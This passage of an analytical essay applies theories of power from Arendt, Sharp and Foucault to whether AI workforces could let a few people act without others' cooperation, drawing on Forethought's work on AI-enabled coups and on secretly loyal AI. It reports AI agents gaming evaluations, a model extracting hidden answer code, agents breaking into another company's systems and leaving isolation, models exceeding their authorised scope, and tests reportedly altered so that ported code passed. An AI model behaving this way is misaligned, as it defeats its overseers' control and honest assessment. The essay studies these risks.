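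But the Department had made its designation under two laws, and Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each law in a separate court. Lin's case concerned a statute about sabotage and subversion by an "adversary". The challenge under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. That court upheld the exclusion on 25 September, which Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

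The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Department had "ample support" for regarding Claude's continued integration into its systems as a national-security risk. PJ Media explains that the law covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology, so it could apply to Anthropic without malicious intent. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, saying the company was excluded because it refused the contract terms. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate".

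The judges disagreed partly about what follows from a product being unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a black box. But the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Unpredictability might then be a reason for caution with every supplier, and the case for excluding Anthropic has to rest on its terms or on distrust of the company.

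In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Department's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over its lawful military uses. This is a reasonable argument for buying from another supplier, but it doesn't support stopping a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the military. That restriction was the part of Hegseth's order that most clearly extended his power beyond his own department.

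On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the petition a week later. They warned that developers could not keep safety promises if any safeguard the Department disliked might lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

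On 18 November the government urged the court to deny Anthropic's petition for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the petition was still undecided, and Morse thought a rehearing was likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Department may keep Claude out of its own systems. Lin's order against the wider measures was still in effect in late September, after the appeals court had ruled.

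Changing suppliers may not free the Department from restrictions. In principles published in July, OpenAI described its contracts with the Department as excluding mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is unclear how much such clauses restrict the Department in practice, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's earlier deal as "safety theater". But if every capable supplier held firmly to the same limits, the Department could not avoid them by switching, and the suppliers together could have something close to the veto that Hegseth attributed to one of them.

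Other parts of the government still want Anthropic's models. Unwire.hk reported that by early December the company was offering Claude Mythos 5.2 to public-sector cybersecurity teams through Amazon's cloud service for the US government. Teams must first pass Anthropic's own verification programme. A rejected team can buy an equally good model from a rival if one is available, but otherwise Anthropic decides whether a public agency can have a model that good.

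## Power that exists only while people act together

The German-American political theorist Hannah Arendt disagreed with most of the definitions so far, which allow one person to have power. *On Violence* (Arendt, 1970) defines power as the human ability "not just to act but to act in concert". On this definition, power belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group keeps together. When we say that a politician is "in power", we mean that a number of people have empowered her to act in their name. She loses that power if the group disappears.

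Suppose ten thousand railway workers elect a strike leader. While they follow her, she can stop every train in the country. If they go back to work, she will still have her office and her gift for speeches, but she will no longer be able to stop the trains. Hobbes would say that she had lost one of her means. In Arendt's view, the power had always belonged to the workers as a group, and it lasted only while they acted together.

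This is still a definition of power as an ability, but the ability belongs to a group. Arendt rejected resources as a measure of power. That wealth does not measure power was, in her view, one of the oldest insights of political science, and she thought the same was becoming true of weapons. She believed a country's arsenal might soon be a poor guide to its strength or to its safety from a much smaller enemy.

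### Power, strength, force, authority and violence

Arendt complained that political scientists used these five words almost interchangeably. She thought they did so because they saw "Who rules whom?" as the central question of politics, which made the words seem like names for different means to the same end. She had made the same complaint a year earlier in an essay, *Reflections on Violence* (1969), but only the book defines each word separately.

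*Strength* belongs to a single person or thing, such as a wrestler or a steel beam. Enough people acting together can always overcome even the strongest individual. *Force*, in her usage, is the energy that physical or social movements release, as in "the forces of nature" or "the force of circumstances".

A person or an office has *authority* when others obey without question, with no need for coercion or persuasion. A father can lose his authority by beating his child, as a tyrant would, or by arguing with the child as an equal. A priest's authority comes from his office, so he can grant a valid absolution even when drunk. Arendt also describes a New York subway train whose doors failed. The passengers refused when the staff asked them to get off, and the line shut down for four hours.

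*Violence* depends on tools. It resembles strength because people design weapons, like other tools, to multiply their natural strength, and the most advanced weapons can replace it.

Arendt thought one of the clearest differences between power and violence is that power always needs many people, while violence can do without them up to a point. A robber with a knife can take a wallet from someone who doesn't support him at all, and he can count on his victim's obedience more than any government can count on its citizens' support. The extreme case of power is everyone against one person, and the extreme case of violence is one person against everyone, which is impossible without weapons.

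Power depends on how many people will act, or at least stand aside. Arendt discusses reports that a handful of unarmed students had broken up large lectures, although most of the class had voted for normal teaching. She thought the reports misunderstood what had happened, because the majority would do no more than vote for the lecture, and by watching with amusement they became the protesters' "latent ally". She asked her readers to imagine a few unarmed Jews trying the same thing against an anti-Semitic professor in Germany before Hitler, when the other students would not have stood aside.

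She thought that power and violence usually occur together. Governments nearly always combine them, which makes it tempting to treat violence as the foundation of power.

### Why no government has rested on violence alone

Arendt claimed that no government based exclusively on violence has ever existed. She argued that weapons do nothing for a ruler until people use them on his behalf. Her argument implicitly assumes that he can frighten people into doing so only with the help of other armed people, and that eventually he needs some who support him for another reason. Every violent ruler therefore depends on power, at least among his helpers.

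Arendt's examples are of regimes that seem to need no support. A totalitarian ruler whose main instrument is torture still needs the secret police and its network of informers. Slaves always outnumbered their master, who controlled them because the masters were organised and supported one another. Arendt cites Xenophon, who valued the Greek city because its citizens acted as bodyguards to one another against slaves and criminals. A master who lived alone among fifty slaves, with no neighbours to call on, would have had good reason to fear them.

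Arendt's most detailed example is armies. She disagreed with theorists who had claimed since the start of the century that better weapons made revolutions less likely. Governments, she argued, had always been so much better armed than people with beer bottles and Molotov cocktails that technical improvements made hardly any difference. A government keeps its advantage only as long as soldiers and police are prepared to use their weapons. Once they no longer are, the rebels may get the weapons, as they did within hours in the Hungarian revolution.

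During the French upheaval of May 1968, President Charles de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see General Massu and other commanders. According to Arendt, he went to ask for the army's support and got it by making concessions. He had to make the trip because giving orders was not enough.

Arendt thought that violence would win a head-on clash with power, and that Gandhi's campaign would have ended in a massacre if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. But she admired one case in which unarmed people succeeded against the Nazis. Bernstein recounts in *Violence* how the Danes refused to help deport their Jewish population, warned Jews to hide, and took them to safety in Sweden in fishing boats.

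Arendt believed that violence can destroy power but never create it. A ruler who breaks up every organised group and then turns on his own supporters ends up with a country in which nothing works. She thought Stalin's successors relaxed his regime because they saw this coming. She acknowledged that there were many other explanations, but gave little evidence for preferring this one.

### One man with a push button

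Arendt thought only robot soldiers could change the dependence of violence on power. She wrote that they "would eliminate the human factor completely" and could conceivably let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. She cites an earlier prediction by M. W. Thring, who wrote in a 1968 book about future weapons that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years".

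The exception follows from her argument because the first step fails if weapons no longer need people to use them. No officer could then refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and the crowd would have no soldiers to win over.

In Arendt's terms, the man with the button would not be powerful, because power belongs to groups and he would have no group behind him. He would have violence that no longer depended on power. But if power is the ability to bring about outcomes, he would have an enormous amount. He could destroy any city he chose, and anyone who wanted to live would have to consider his wishes, so he would also have power over other people. Arendt herself wrote that the most "instant and perfect obedience" comes from the barrel of a gun.

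This disagreement is partly about how to use the word "power", but Arendt's position also has practical implications. The man could threaten to kill a hospital's surgeons unless they came to work, and they probably would come. He would find it much harder to make them train good successors, or tell him frankly that his last order had killed patients. If Arendt is right, fear is a poor substitute for willing cooperation, so there would be a lot he couldn't achieve. But that limit would do little to protect everyone else if all he wanted was to remain unopposed.

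In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz describes military drones as increasingly close to the robots Arendt feared. He concedes that people must build, program and maintain them, so no tyrant is fully independent. But he thinks an electrician or a programmer can justify doing his job in a violent state far more easily than a soldier who has to shoot dissenters. This seems plausible, and it suggests that a ruler could depend much less on other people's consciences well before he could do without their labour. Whether AI could also replace these workers is a separate question.

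### Sharp and Foucault

The American political scientist Gene Sharp used a similar idea to explain how unarmed people can bring down a government. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the people who obey and assist him, their skills and knowledge, psychological factors such as habits of obedience, material resources, and sanctions (punishments). All six depend on other people's cooperation. For instance, a treasury is of little use to a ruler if the clerks stop collecting taxes.

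Sharp describes how this dependence can bring a ruler down. People who no longer accept his right to command begin to withhold their help, so he has to rely more on punishment. But he depends on police officers and soldiers to carry it out, and they may do so half-heartedly or mutiny. Punishment also works only if it frightens people into obeying again. If enough of them hold out for long enough, Sharp thinks, the ruler becomes an ordinary person.

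The French philosopher Michel Foucault held in *The Subject and Power* that power exists only when someone exercises it, which means acting on other people's actions. He rejected the idea that anyone possesses it. A teacher who arranges the desks so that she can see every pupil's hands exercises power over what they do, even if she never punishes anybody. In *Foucault Interview*, Foucault describes power as an unequal relation between two free people, which can sometimes be reversed. He distinguished it from domination, by which he meant, roughly, a relation so rigid that the weaker side has very little room to change it. *A minimum of domination* (Freyenhagen, 2026) examines this distinction.

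All three deny that power is something stored inside a ruler, but they disagree about what it is. A hypothetical dockworkers' union illustrates the disagreement. Its members won a strike two years ago and still trust one another, but nobody is on strike now.

Sharp would say that the union has power. He thought that groups and governments can possess power, and that it can influence others merely by being there in reserve. Arendt would agree that the members have power while they hold together, but not that they could save it for later. The Hannah Arendt Center's post *Habermas on Arendt's Conception of Power* (2013) quotes her statement in *The Human Condition* that power "cannot be stored up and kept in reserve for emergencies". If the members fell out, a full strike fund wouldn't restore their power. Foucault would look at what people are doing. He would find an exercise of power if the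 port's manager dropped a plan to cut crews because the union had been hinting at a strike, but not if the union's existence affected nobody's conduct.

They also differ on why people comply. Sharp's theory applies whatever the reason, and the motives he recognised include habit, self-interest and fear of punishment (Martin, 1989, *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*). Arendt thinks power rests only on support, and classes obedience at gunpoint as an effect of violence. Foucault doesn't require support, but he does require that the other person could act differently. He thought power reaches its limit when one side is totally impotent.

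They would therefore describe robot soldiers differently. Sharp would see a sanction that no longer depended on soldiers' obedience, a source of power his theory doesn't allow for, although people might still refuse to give in. Foucault would count using robots to frighten people into staying indoors as an exercise of power over them, but not using robots to kill them, while Arendt would call both violence.

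Foucault's view comes close to the exercise fallacy because it ties power to its use. It works well for studying how a school or a prison shapes what people do, which was Foucault's interest, but less well for judging what a government could do next year that it hasn't yet tried.

### Strategy, conflict and minority rule

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas admired Arendt's account of where power comes from but thought it left out much of politics. In *Hannah Arendt's Communications Concept of Power*, he reads her as defining power as the ability to agree on a common course of action through unconstrained communication. She treats reaching agreement as an end in itself and regards strategic action, in which people calculate how to get their way, as essentially unpolitical. But politicians spend much of their time on strategy, such as trading votes, timing elections to suit themselves and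 keeping rivals out of office.

Arendt has a partial reply, since she says explicitly that governments use their power to achieve goals. She argues that a group has to exist before it can pursue anything, and that it usually outlasts any particular aim. She also doesn't think power always comes from free discussion. She warns that a majority unrestrained by a constitution can suppress minorities and stifle dissent without any violence, and she counts this as power. Kenney (1991), in *Habermas y el concepto de poder en la obra de Arendt*, argues that Habermas's reading rests on fundamental misunderstandings.

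Even so, Habermas was right that Arendt says much more about how people create power than about how an unpopular prime minister can hold on to it. According to Flynn's *Communicative Power*, Habermas later adapted her idea, making citizens' "communicative power" the source of all political power.

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Lukes instead objected that Arendt, like Parsons, defines power in a way that hides how some people exercise it over others. If power is always something people have together, it becomes hard to ask who has it over whom, which Lukes thought was most of what we want to know.

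Arendt could answer that she has other words for conflict. She discusses massacres, slavery and police terror at length as violence and domination. Some conflict also counts as power on her own definition, as when a majority silences a minority. But she would also need a way to describe a landlord who can make a tenant obey by threatening to evict her. He isn't violent, he has no authority in the tenant's eyes, and they are not acting in concert. Arendt would probably point to the courts and bailiffs behind him, and to the citizens who support them. This explains why his threat works, but the tenant's problem is still the landlord's power over her. Lukes seems right on this point, which is a reason to keep the term "power over" even if one accepts everything Arendt says about where such power comes from.

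Minority rule is more awkward for Arendt and Sharp because it raises a question of fact. If rulers depend on the people they rule, small groups should not be able to govern large, unwilling populations for long. Yet in apartheid South Africa, a white minority that never made up much more than a fifth of the population excluded the black majority from national government for decades.

Arendt and Sharp would both reply that a small organised group can be stronger than a large disorganised one. Arendt made this point about slave owners. Sharp writes that united rulers can deal with their subjects one by one when the majority has no independent organisations. He therefore thought that a society's ability to resist depends on bodies such as churches, unions and villages that can act independently.

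Martin thinks Sharp still makes refusal sound too much like a simple decision. A factory's employees could in principle all leave and start production somewhere else, but if they moved onto someone else's property the police would evict them, and their old employer would easily find replacements. Each worker may detest the arrangement and still have good reason to keep coming to work. Calling this consent is a stretch, though Martin accepts that Sharp's simpler picture is more useful to activists than most theories of social structure.

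Martin also discusses Koen Koch's objection that modern states have so many sources of power that losing popular support would hardly affect them. Martin replies that Sharp counted police officers and soldiers among the people whose consent a ruler needs. This answers Koch well but makes the theory less reassuring. Arendt also accepted that a tyrant's helpers "may be rather restricted" in number. If a ruler can survive on the loyalty of a few well-organised helpers, most other people may have very little leverage over him.

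Syria shows both how long such a regime can last and how it can end. Berkowitz wrote in 2013 that Bashar al-Assad had kept his position through unrestrained violence, but had irreparably damaged his power by doing so. Assad ruled for another eleven years, with Russian and Iranian help. When rebels advanced in late 2024, much of his army stopped fighting, and he fled the country within two weeks.

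## Whether AI can take the place of cooperators

Assad fell once enough of the people he relied on stopped fighting for him. The argument that AI could free leaders from this kind of dependence has five premises:

1. Large undertakings need many cooperators.
2. Cooperators can refuse, and this limits what their leaders can do.
3. AI can do the cooperators' work.
4. The AI obeys the few people who direct it.
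5. Nobody else can restore the check that the cooperators provided.

If all five are true, a few people can do what once needed the cooperation of many, and everyone else has lost a way to stop them.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops this argument in detail for illegal seizures of power and describes three risk factors. First, the leaders of a government, an army or an AI company might replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Second, someone might give AI systems secret loyalties, so that they appear to serve an institution but really serve that person. Third, a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as strategy, persuasion or weapons research.

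A loyal workforce would make premises three and four true. Secret loyalties would let a few people command AI that everyone else trusted, and exclusive access would make it hard for anyone to restore the check. But all three factors depend on AI much more capable than any that existed in April 2025, and the two loyalty factors also depend on governments or armies using such AI. Forethought noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years, but that there was broad disagreement about this.

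### How many refusals it takes to stop a project

80,000 Hours cites the enormous workforces of the Manhattan Project and Amazon, which are good evidence for the first premise but weaker evidence that the workers could have stopped anything. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built or ran plants without knowing what the plants were for, and Amazon can usually replace a warehouse worker who walks out.

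Suppose a project needs 1,000 people, each of whom has an independent 1% chance of refusing, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. The probability that all 1,000 comply is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If the project needs only ten people, that probability is about 90%. Having AI do the work of the other 990 would therefore seem to make a project that was almost certain to be stopped likely to go ahead.

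But few real projects collapse when one person in a thousand walks out. Suppose the project can lose 50 of its 1,000 people and carry on. On average ten will refuse, and the number will usually be between four and sixteen. The probability that more than 50 refuse is less than one in a billion billion, so these people provide practically no check on the project, even though they are as ready to refuse as before.

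The result changes quickly if refusal becomes more common. When each person refuses with probability 3%, the project still almost always goes ahead. At 5% its chances are about even, and at 7% it almost always fails.

A low rate of refusal can still matter if some people are indispensable. If ten of the 1,000 have skills that nobody else has, and the project needs all ten, it will fail about 10% of the time, even if the leader can easily replace everyone else.

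It can also matter whether people coordinate. Suppose everyone waits for a supreme court ruling and will refuse if the court declares the project illegal, which it has a 1% chance of doing. Each person is still only 1% likely to refuse, but the project now has a 1% chance of failing instead of almost no chance.

The number of people AI replaces is therefore a poor guide to how much freedom the leader gains. Scattered refusals by 990 people never threatened the project, so replacing them gains the leader nothing if they could not have organised, but a great deal if they had a union. Either way, the ten specialists can still stop the project by resigning.

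What we know about coups fits this fairly well. In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so whether a coup succeeds depends on what they expect one another to do. A faction can therefore prevail over a majority that dislikes it if the members of the majority don't know how many others agree with them. These expectations can also protect a democracy. Davidson thinks American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too, which makes it very hard for a president to recruit them for a coup.

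People outside the army can also refuse to cooperate, even after a group has seized power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with how it ran the country. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI would change this, because rulers could use it to replace people who wouldn't cooperate.

He also points out that politicians who are dismantling checks on their power need a justification their supporters can rally behind. They drop plans their supporters wouldn't accept before anyone has to refuse, so a historian who counted only refusals would miss this limit on their power.

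So the second premise is true only of some cooperators. Also, a great many people have cooperated with terrible governments, and the fact that they could have refused did not save the victims.

### How much work AI can do unaided

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a skilled person would need. It usually reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these measurements on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

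Models did much worse when METR gave them work that requires judgment. In one exercise, they designed new tests for AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how well agents perform real tasks in their own research departments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, estimates that agents succeeded without help on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing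 the code that runs finished models.

The median researcher in a survey would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months to keep the agents. This implies that many researchers already value the agents more than several of their colleagues, but it doesn't follow that the agents could do those colleagues' jobs. Staff told OpenAI that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still came mostly from people (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026)). One believed he was better than the agents at choosing which ideas to pursue, but was not at all sure that this would last.

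In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam sets a higher standard, requiring agents to succeed four times out of five. He estimates that agents can meet it on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's earlier chart are 33 and 41 times as long. He thinks the gap exists partly because test tasks are tidier than real ones, and partly because METR timed skilled programmers who were not experts in the task at hand. His OpenAI figure includes a generous adjustment for tasks that may have been impossible, so the gap would be even larger without it.

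Naam's standard matters to a leader who wants to do without people. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, an AI completes each with probability 80%, and nobody notices its mistakes. The plan succeeds about 1% of the time. The chance of failure grows with each step, just as it grows with each person who could refuse in a project that needs everybody. But if something reliably catches each mistake, the AI can retry each step until it gets it right, so 80% is good enough.

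This helps explain why AI has come furthest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. In other fields, a person usually has to check it. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people much effort to correct.

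### The port of Bun

The best example so far of one person directing a large AI workforce is Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. In May 2026 he used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which rules out many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes.

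Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun in Rust. He spent about three hours discussing the translation with Claude, which turned the discussion into a guide of about 600 lines. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files and had other Claude sessions criticise the results. Then he ran 64 agents at once. Within minutes they were undoing one another's changes, so he had their instructions rewritten.

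The agents then translated 535,496 lines of code in about two days. The result did not run, and they had to fix around 16,000 errors, partly overnight while Sumner and his team slept. They spent most of the remaining time getting the new version to pass Bun's tests. Sumner merged it into the project eleven days after he started. At Anthropic's list prices, the computing would have cost about $165,000. Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

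Sumner has an interest in making this sound impressive, since he discloses in Bun (2026) that he works for Anthropic and that a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model did much of the work. But outsiders could confirm some of his claims. The programmer Simon Willison searched his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust files in it (*Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, 2026). The translated version was therefore already in everyday use in July.

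The project suited AI unusually well. Bun had a test suite with a million checks that worked whichever language Bun was written in, so the agents could find out whether they had succeeded. No comparable test exists for a foreign policy or a hospital merger. Sumner would also have been hard to replace. He had written the first version of Bun, and in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he recalled monitoring the agents for most of the eleven days and reading their output by hand to look for problems.

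The port also left a lot to do. Critics complained in May that some tests had changed to let the Rust version pass, and users reported bugs that the Zig version did not have (Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*). Sumner announced a stable release for 7 July, but it did not appear until 20 August, when Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026), in *Bun 1.4*, presented it under five names. (Some of Bun's troubles were older than the port. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, who created Zig and is hardly neutral, says that Bun's code had been horrifying his team for some time.)

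Meanwhile, the number of changes proposed by the project's bot and awaiting a decision rose from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475 on 27 July (Lockwood, 2026, *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*). By mid-August the project had more than 5,000 open proposals from all sources, and bots had made over 17,000 changes to the code in a month, against Sumner's 790 (Piirainen, *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*). Some of the backlog may be duplicates and abandoned attempts, but it still suggests that when AI makes code easy to write, deciding what to accept becomes the bottleneck.

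Sumner said that his team would never have spent a year on the port, during which they could not have improved anything else, and that the realistic alternative was to go on fixing bugs forever. So he did not replace three engineers. Doing the port by hand would have meant persuading colleagues to give up a year and users to wait, whereas with the agents he needed hardly anyone's agreement. On 5 May he was still telling other programmers that the new code might never become part of Bun, and he merged it nine days later. A software port is harmless, but it illustrates 80,000 Hours' worry that people with AI workforces could do big things without first convincing a large staff that those things are acceptable.

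### Physical, military and administrative work

Most large undertakings aren't software projects. The Manhattan Project needed people to pour concrete, lay pipes and operate machinery, and an AI that can only write code could have replaced few of them. Forethought cited a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this might fall below $1 with mass production, but it thought robots would need significant technological progress before they could match people at every physical task.

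Soldiers matter most to the argument about coups because they can use force against everyone else. Arendt's robot soldiers would have to replace them completely, including their judgment about whom to shoot. In 2025, Forethought described military AI as following instructions, with human operators responsible for staying within the law. It did not think autonomous systems were widespread enough to make the coups it described possible, but it expected competition between armies to change this. It also argued that the danger could become serious before an army was fully automated, since some successful coups have involved only a small part of the armed forces.

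Administrative work is much closer to what AI can already do, because much of it consists of reading and writing documents. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and aimed it partly at this kind of work. One test consists of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. OpenAI reports that the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*). A tax office that ran on this model would still need many people to check the model's work, though possibly fewer than it employs now.

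Rulers depend on officials as well as soldiers, and a government could automate its offices long before it had robot soldiers. Forethought thinks loyal AI in government could make surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents much easier. An official who quietly loses a file or warns a friend has sometimes been the only protection a dissident had. If AI takes over this work first, a government could depend much less on its staff while its army was still entirely human.

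### Whether the AI would obey

An AI workforce might consist of thousands of copies of one model. Since they would share the same training, they would probably all respond to an order in much the same way, unless someone gave them different instructions. In the calculation above, they would be more like a single indispensable person than 1,000 people who decide separately. Whoever controls the training could decide in advance how the copies would tend to respond to orders.

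Forethought doesn't expect AI to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. There will be pressure to make it follow the law, particularly in armies and governments. But leaders have reasons to want loyal systems even if they don't plan to seize power, and it is hard to specify what AI should do when authorities conflict. In a constitutional crisis, for example, a president and a court may accuse each other of breaking the law. Many people would worry about letting the AI decide for itself, but requiring it to follow the president would remove a check on presidential power when the country needed one.

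In 2026, developers had trouble keeping AI within anyone's authority. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counted it as cheating when a model exploited faults in the test or used methods the task prohibited. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR warned that its prompts might have affected how often the model cheated. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's summary, which makes the unflattering result more credible.

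In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No one at OpenAI had told them to attack another company. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They were supposed to work in isolation but had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

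OpenAI then abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These cases count against the fourth premise. A head of state who used agents like these would take an enormous risk, because they might ignore the limits of an order or do something conspicuous that revealed the plan. He would need people to watch them, and those people could refuse to help or could expose him. Unreliable AI therefore makes it harder for a few people to act without depending on others.

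The unreliability of AI agents doesn't protect the public as a conscientious staff did. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd does so because of what he has been ordered to do. Agents that attack a company to find out how a test is scored may be just as willing to carry out a terrible order as a harmless one, and as likely to go beyond their instructions in either case. Large numbers of capable agents that nobody controls could also do serious damage without serving any human's ambition. Forethought considers how the two dangers could combine if someone staged a coup with AI that only appeared to be loyal. The coup might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself.

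Developers have strong reasons to make their models more obedient. At OpenAI, researchers documented 77% more work on safety and alignment (making AI behave as intended) in September than in January, and this work grew faster after the Hugging Face incident. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months of the reports that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. If this work succeeds, agents that nobody controls will pose less danger. But the fourth premise will also become more plausible, unless developers train AI to refuse some of its directors' orders.

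### Bottlenecks, rivals and institutions

Even if AI becomes both capable and obedient, a leader might still depend on a few people whom it can't replace, and automation could make those people more powerful than before. Someone who does one of a project's 1,000 jobs may be easy to do without. But if AI does the other 999 and still can't do hers, the whole project has to wait for her, as Bun's port would have waited for Sumner. AI also needs people to keep it running, including data centre technicians and power station workers.

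This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon make leaders independent of everybody, but it is less reassuring as a protection for everyone else. A leader who needs ten people instead of 1,000 can choose them carefully and pay them extremely well. If each person's probability of refusing falls from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that all ten comply rises from 90% to 99%. The indispensable expert may also be the leader, as Sumner was, and so be unlikely to refuse to work on the project.

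Rivals could also restore the check. Forethought accepts that if everyone had access to the same powerful AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could use their AI to resist. The leading companies currently seem to be close competitors. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored only 5.5 percentage points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one test of professional work, though Astra cost about a twentieth as much.

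Forethought expects access to become more unequal. Training costs are rising, governments may merge AI projects for security, and a company whose AI speeds up its own research could increase its lead over the rest. There is some evidence of such a speed-up. In November METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI (Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But Anthropic had METR redact important parts of the evidence. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs could account for much of the acceleration.

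Mowshowitz also stresses that companies have internal models more powerful than the ones they sell. This makes it harder for rivals to act as a check, because they may not know how far behind they are.

Even if rivals remain equal, the balance between them may protect only the rivals. If two companies each had an AI workforce that could block anything the other tried, neither could rule alone, which is better than having one company in charge. But if neither needed the public's cooperation, they could agree to divide control between them and nobody else could stop them, so power would still be concentrated in two actors.

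Courts, legislatures and armies would resist as well. 80,000 Hours points out that mature democracies almost never have coups, and that almost everyone has an interest in preventing an extreme concentration of power. Davidson worries more about elected leaders who remove the checks on their power one at a time, citing Venezuela and Hungary. The leaders of both countries faced years of opposition. An actor with much better AI than its opponents would still have to overcome such opposition, though it might succeed more often.

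An institution's ability to resist depends partly on who works for it. When a court orders a president to stop doing something, the order takes effect because officials and police officers are willing to carry it out. If AI systems controlled by the president replace them, the court may have no one to enforce its rulings. Institutional resistance is therefore most valuable early, while humans still enforce the law.

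Governments can also take an AI workforce away from its users. When Gergely met Sumner in the summer of 2026, Sumner was reluctant to discuss the Bun port because US export controls had made Claude Fable unavailable. The government later resolved the matter and the model became available again. No government could have withdrawn 64 human programmers so easily. This power is a strong check on a company that depends on AI, but it doesn't help if the people who need checking run the government.

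## How power could concentrate without being seized

Power, in the sense of an ability, can become concentrated while every office, bank account and legal right stays with the same holder. This can happen without any event like a coup, which takes place on a particular day and after which historians can usually say who took which office from whom.

Power might concentrate in three ways without anyone seizing it. One actor's abilities may grow much faster than anyone else's. People may keep their possessions and rights but be able to achieve less with them. Or people may lose the capacity to notice what is happening or to organise against it. These processes can occur together, but a remedy for one may not work against another.

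### Outgrowing everyone else

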